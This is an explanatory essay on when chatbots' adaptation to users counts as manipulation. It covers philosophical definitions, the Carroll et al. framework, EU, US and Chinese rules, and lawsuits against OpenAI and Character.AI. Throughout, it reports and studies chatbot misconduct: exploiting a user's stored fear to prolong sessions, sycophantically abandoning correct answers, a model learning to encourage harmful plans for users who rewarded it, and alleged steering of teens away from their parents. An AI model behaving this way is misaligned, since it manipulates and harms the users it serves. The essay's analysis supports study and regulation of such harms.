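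The model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. That supports a loop but does not prove one, because something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could affect what the user writes for days. The labels were also unreliable, since human readers disagreed with the software about roughly a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. Mehta and colleagues note that it would be unethical to vary a chatbot's behaviour to test whether it causes delusions.

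## When adapting to a user counts as manipulation, in philosophy and law

A chatbot can make a user certain of a false belief by repeatedly echoing it, even if nobody intended that effect. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. Legislators have mostly avoided the dispute, either by banning only manipulation that does serious harm or by regulating particular chatbot features.

### Three definitions of manipulation

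*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. People can allow for a friend's open attempt to persuade them, but when the influence is hidden, they may act on someone else's reasons while taking them for their own. Susser and colleagues consider this loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any money the person loses.

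Their account explains why a detailed profile is worrying, since it can reveal a person's weaknesses. But plenty of manipulation seems to happen in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people can hardly miss nagging, peer pressure or a guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the example of a woman who works in online marketing. She knows why she sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

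Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether someone had acted manipulatively would then depend on how alert the other person was, and governments might teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining companies. Chatbot companies now show users summaries of their profiles. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company could avoid the charge by explaining clearly how the profile shaped an answer, but that explanation might not be enough if manipulation can be open.

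Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Noggle defines manipulative action as trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

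In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about lay-offs at work. Her partner Jack reminds her of them while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. This is manipulation because the lay-offs have nothing to do with the holidays, even though Jack has told no lies and Jill may realise what he is doing.

On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of the other person's ideal settings. This makes manipulation similar to lying, since people who sincerely say something false are not lying. Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of other races is not manipulating anyone, though the racist may be doing something worse.

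Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method of bringing that about without caring whether it will show the person any reasons for it. The manipulator need not hide anything or intend any harm. Parents often influence small children in this way, and Klenk suspects that it is often permissible. Calling a chatbot manipulative in this sense therefore does not imply that it did anything wrong, although in everyday speech the word is nearly always a criticism.

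A chatbot has to word every answer somehow, but this does not show that it is acceptable to pick the wording that suits the user, as a defender of chatbots might argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to this kind of argument. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

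### A fear, a belief and a good argument

The definitions can be compared on three invented cases.

Nadia once told a companion chatbot that she dreads being alone at night. When she says she is going to bed, it asks whether she will be all right on her own, and she stays for another half hour. This chatbot uses stored information about its user, unlike the apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

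Leila, the laboratory worker whose colleague puts his name on her results, believes that complaining to a manager always backfires. The chatbot has saved this belief and advises her to wait, on the grounds that complaints tend to backfire.

Omar asks a chatbot whether to insulate his loft. His profile indicates that he worries about his bills and has no interest in the climate. The chatbot tells him, accurately, how much money he would save and doesn't mention emissions.

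| Case | Hidden influence | Moving someone away from an ideal | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's fear | Manipulation, unless she sees what the chatbot is doing | Manipulation, if the influencer thinks her fear has no bearing on when she should go to bed | Manipulation, if the chatbot would have used anything that kept her there |
| Leila's belief | Manipulation, if the advice exploits a wish to hear that she is right | An honest mistake if the influencer shares her belief, but manipulation if not | Manipulation, if the chatbot agrees only because agreement pleases her |
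| Omar's savings | Not manipulation, because the argument exploits no weakness | Not manipulation, because the argument is true and relevant | Depends on whether the chatbot would equally have used a bad argument that worked |

Nadia's case is the clearest and closely resembles what Jack does to Jill. But suppose she thinks "it's trying to keep me here" and stays anyway. The influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues could not call it manipulation. Most people probably still would, and so would the philosophers who count pressure short of coercion as manipulative. On Noggle's account, the influence would not be manipulation if there had been a burglary next door that week, because Nadia's fear would then be relevant.

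The definitions differ most on Leila's case. She can see the advice but not the saved note behind it, so the influence is at least partly hidden. Noggle's account depends on whether the adviser believes what it tells her. That is an odd question to ask about a language model, but it has some meaning for the models in the MIST benchmark that dropped a correct answer for the user's wrong one. They had a better answer available, so giving the worse one looks more like flattery than an honest mistake.

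Omar's case shows how demanding Klenk's definition is. A chatbot trained only to win people over might use the argument about bills because it works, and would have used a misleading one if that had worked better, so Omar gets good advice by luck. Another chatbot, trained to help people see their own reasons, might send him the same words without manipulating him. Only the training goal would make the first chatbot manipulative and the second not, as the third position implies. The profile matters more in Nadia's case, because it was the chatbot's only source of information about what she was afraid of.

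### Manipulation that nobody intended

In all three accounts, the manipulator intends something, or at least has an aim. A company may never have wanted its chatbot to mention Nadia's fear, and it is unclear whether the chatbot can want anything.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into four elements that researchers can study separately: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

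A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward. If one route to the reward passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. The chatbot that reviews a writer's weekly stories has such an incentive, but it won't necessarily flatter the writer, because it may have had too little data or training to learn to.

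Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents. They say it implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that the system's designers remain responsible for making it safe.

They describe several ways to test for intent, but researchers don't generally accept any of them. One is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. With Nadia's chatbot, researchers could first see whether it mentions users' fears mainly when they are about to leave. They could then train it further with simulated users who leave sooner when reminded of a fear. If the reminders stopped, that would suggest the chatbot had been using them to keep people talking. If they continued, the chatbot might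 just have copied a habit from human conversations in its training data.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes close to showing intent in this sense. Their model encouraged harmful plans only among the few simulated users who rewarded it for doing so, which is hard to explain as an accident.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Nadia's half hour would then be coercion if she saw through the question, which seems too strong, since she could have closed the app. It is also unclear what a user has to be unaware of. Leila may know that her chatbot has a memory, but not which note it used or what its developer rewarded. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

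The most disputed value judgments are about harm. One approach compares people with how they would have turned out without the system, but people also change without it, and researchers would have to decide which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid judging harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that, under this definition, a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulative by design.

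They suggest that a company ask users how much time they want to spend on its service next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. If Nadia said she wanted to be asleep by eleven, a chatbot that used her fear to keep her up would clearly be acting against her wishes, whichever definition of manipulation is right. The company would have a conflict of interest, though, because some users would ask for less time than it wants them to spend.

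### What the EU forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet two conditions. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The same standards for distorted behaviour and significant harm apply.

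The word "purposefully" seems to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published while the law was still a draft, proposes applying Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, under which a system could act purposefully without reasoning as a person does. According to the recitals of the final Act, which explain its purpose, a company need not have intended to cause significant harm, and harm can accumulate over time, which matters for long-term use.

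Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans, the first ban can apply even if a system learned manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. The guidelines also discuss companion apps that use emotional cues to make people attached and encourage behaviour resembling addiction.

The harm requirement makes the legal ban much narrower than any of the philosophical definitions. Half an hour of lost sleep is not significant harm, so the ban would probably not cover what happened to Nadia that evening. If the chatbot kept her up every night for a year and she lost her job, a regulator might have a case, but would still have to show that the chatbot's technique caused the loss. Leila's bad advice and Omar's good advice are even less likely to fall under the ban. The list of vulnerabilities does not name loneliness, the weakness that a companion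 chatbot is best placed to exploit, though a regulator might argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act would address "addictive design" more directly, but neither is law yet. They target features of services, so a regulator would not have to prove that a particular user's judgement was impaired. It is not yet clear how far the final versions will apply to chatbots.

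### What American states and China require

Sixteen American states passed laws on chatbots in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Ten of the laws had specific provisions for minors. Many states modelled their proposals on California's SB 243, which passed in 2025.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure to prevent content that encourages self-harm, and to keep sexually explicit material away from users they know to be minors. They must also tell minors that the chatbot is not human and remind them every three hours to take a break. None of these duties directly limits dependence, persuasion or the use of a profile. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives won changes to the bill, such as exemptions for smart speakers and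 video games.

Proposals in other states usually require similar warnings and crisis procedures. JCOTS reports that they also often set stricter rules for minors, such as limits on manipulative design features and unpredictable rewards, which gambling machines use to keep people playing. Because of their many exemptions, some of these laws might not cover mainstream chatbots. Phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are also vague, and there is no technical agency to clarify them.

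In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of more direct rules for humanlike AI services. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. Providers would have to look for signs of dependence and intervene in serious cases. They would also have to let people leave an emotional companion easily, which would apply to Nadia's chatbot.

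| Measure | Status | Reminder | Other duties that bear on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Law | Every 3 hours to take a break, for minors | None directly |
| US Congress, KIDS Act (unrelated to the EU's) | Passed by the House of Representatives by August 2026 | After 3 hours to take a break, for minors | Crisis resources for minors |
| Virginia, SB 796 | Held over for study in 2026 | Every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human | Identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk |
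| China, draft rules | Published in December 2025 | After 2 hours of continuous use | No designing for dependence, and an easy exit |
| JCOTS, policy options | Advice to Virginia's legislature | Every 2 hours to take a break, for all users | Usage summaries, an easy exit and less sycophancy by default |

Some of the Virginia texts treat memory as a sign of risk. HB 635, another bill that Virginia held over, defined a companion chatbot partly by its ability to retain information from earlier interactions. JCOTS suggests that chatbots should by default keep nothing between chats with minors, and that chatbots should be exempt from some rules if people cannot return to an ongoing conversation that the chatbot remembers. These proposals would put the critics' position into law. They go beyond the evidence from the memory trials, which found small effects, but those trials studied only adults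 and so cannot rule out a larger effect on minors.

American rules may also face a constitutional challenge. JCOTS notes an unresolved debate about whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech and whether users have a right to receive it. A rule requiring an easy exit might be easier to defend than one restricting chatbot output.

### The lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits accuse the company of breaking state consumer protection laws.

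Eight U.S. states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and in some cases encourages people to harm themselves or others. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* also lists unhealthy emotional dependence among the alleged harms. OpenAI disputes the allegations, and the courts have yet to rule on them.

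Most of the reported allegations blame how OpenAI designed and promoted ChatGPT for everyone, which fits the third position better than the critics' case against profiles. Arizona comes closest to alleging harm from profiling. The state claims that ChatGPT urged young users to reveal private details about themselves and at times steered them away from telling their parents or friends. If that is true, the chatbot was collecting material for a profile and helping to keep that information from the people most likely to notice a problem.

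OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and model protections suited to a user's age, and said it wanted industry-wide rules. Two months before its reply, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards.

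The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can guarantee that the models will stay aligned with human values, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026), but this demand has little to do with dependence.

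Several earlier cases make more specific claims about dependence:

- In January 2026, Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors.
- In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleged that the company promoted ChatGPT in ways that led people to believe it had clinical expertise.
- In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint says that the company designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence, and it lists the memory feature, which stored intimate details about their son, among the causes. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

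The parents' complaint comes closest to testing the critics' position in court. But the parents blame several features together, including flattery, humanlike manners and constant availability, so a jury could find for them without deciding whether the chatbot's memory made any difference.

The most important early ruling came in a mother's suit against Character.AI over the death of her son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a verdict on whether the chatbot was addictive or manipulative.

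States have had more success against social media companies. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict that New Mexico won against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. These results show that courts and companies take claims about design seriously, but a settlement is not a finding of fact, and each case depended on evidence about a particular product.

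A state suing under consumer protection law can win by showing that the company's claims about safety were misleading, without proving that the product is addictive in the clinical sense. This makes the suits easier to win, but a victory might be little evidence of whether the product is addictive or manipulative.

Personalisation can make such cases harder to prove. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood a message. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who argues that this test works badly when a company aims a message at one person at one moment. Willis also warns that companies may produce so many versions that they cannot monitor them all or recover the one a customer saw. Chatbots at least leave a transcript, but a court would also need the notes in Leila's profile that day and the version of the model that used them to explain why she got her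 advice.

### Whether the remedies work

JCOTS calls the available policy solutions untested but still recommends acting. It argues that governments waited too long for conclusive evidence about social media, while voluntary safeguards often failed. Its proposals include a review of the data after one year. One of the bills in Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

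No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders reduce dependence on chatbots, although they are among the most common remedies. They may not do much, because someone who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes every night and cannot give it up would never see a reminder that appears after two or three hours. A reminder might help people who chat until three in the morning, but it might also be easy to dismiss. OpenAI has offered reminders since 2025 and could test their effect by showing them to a random half of its users.

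Telling people that they are talking to a machine also seems unlikely to do much by itself. ELIZA's most famous user had watched its creator build it, and so knew it was a program. Warnings about tailored political advertisements did not remove their persuasive advantage either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a more ambitious kind of disclosure, an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The interface succeeds if people's beliefs then shift less towards the chatbot's hidden objective. If it worked, it would help more with hidden influence than with the open kind that worries Klenk.

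Other remedies have better support, although the researchers were not testing laws. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments support requiring chatbots to let people leave. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some support to limiting sycophancy by default, and Kirk and colleagues' results give some support to limiting relationship-seeking. Regulators could apply all three rules even to chatbots that store nothing about users.
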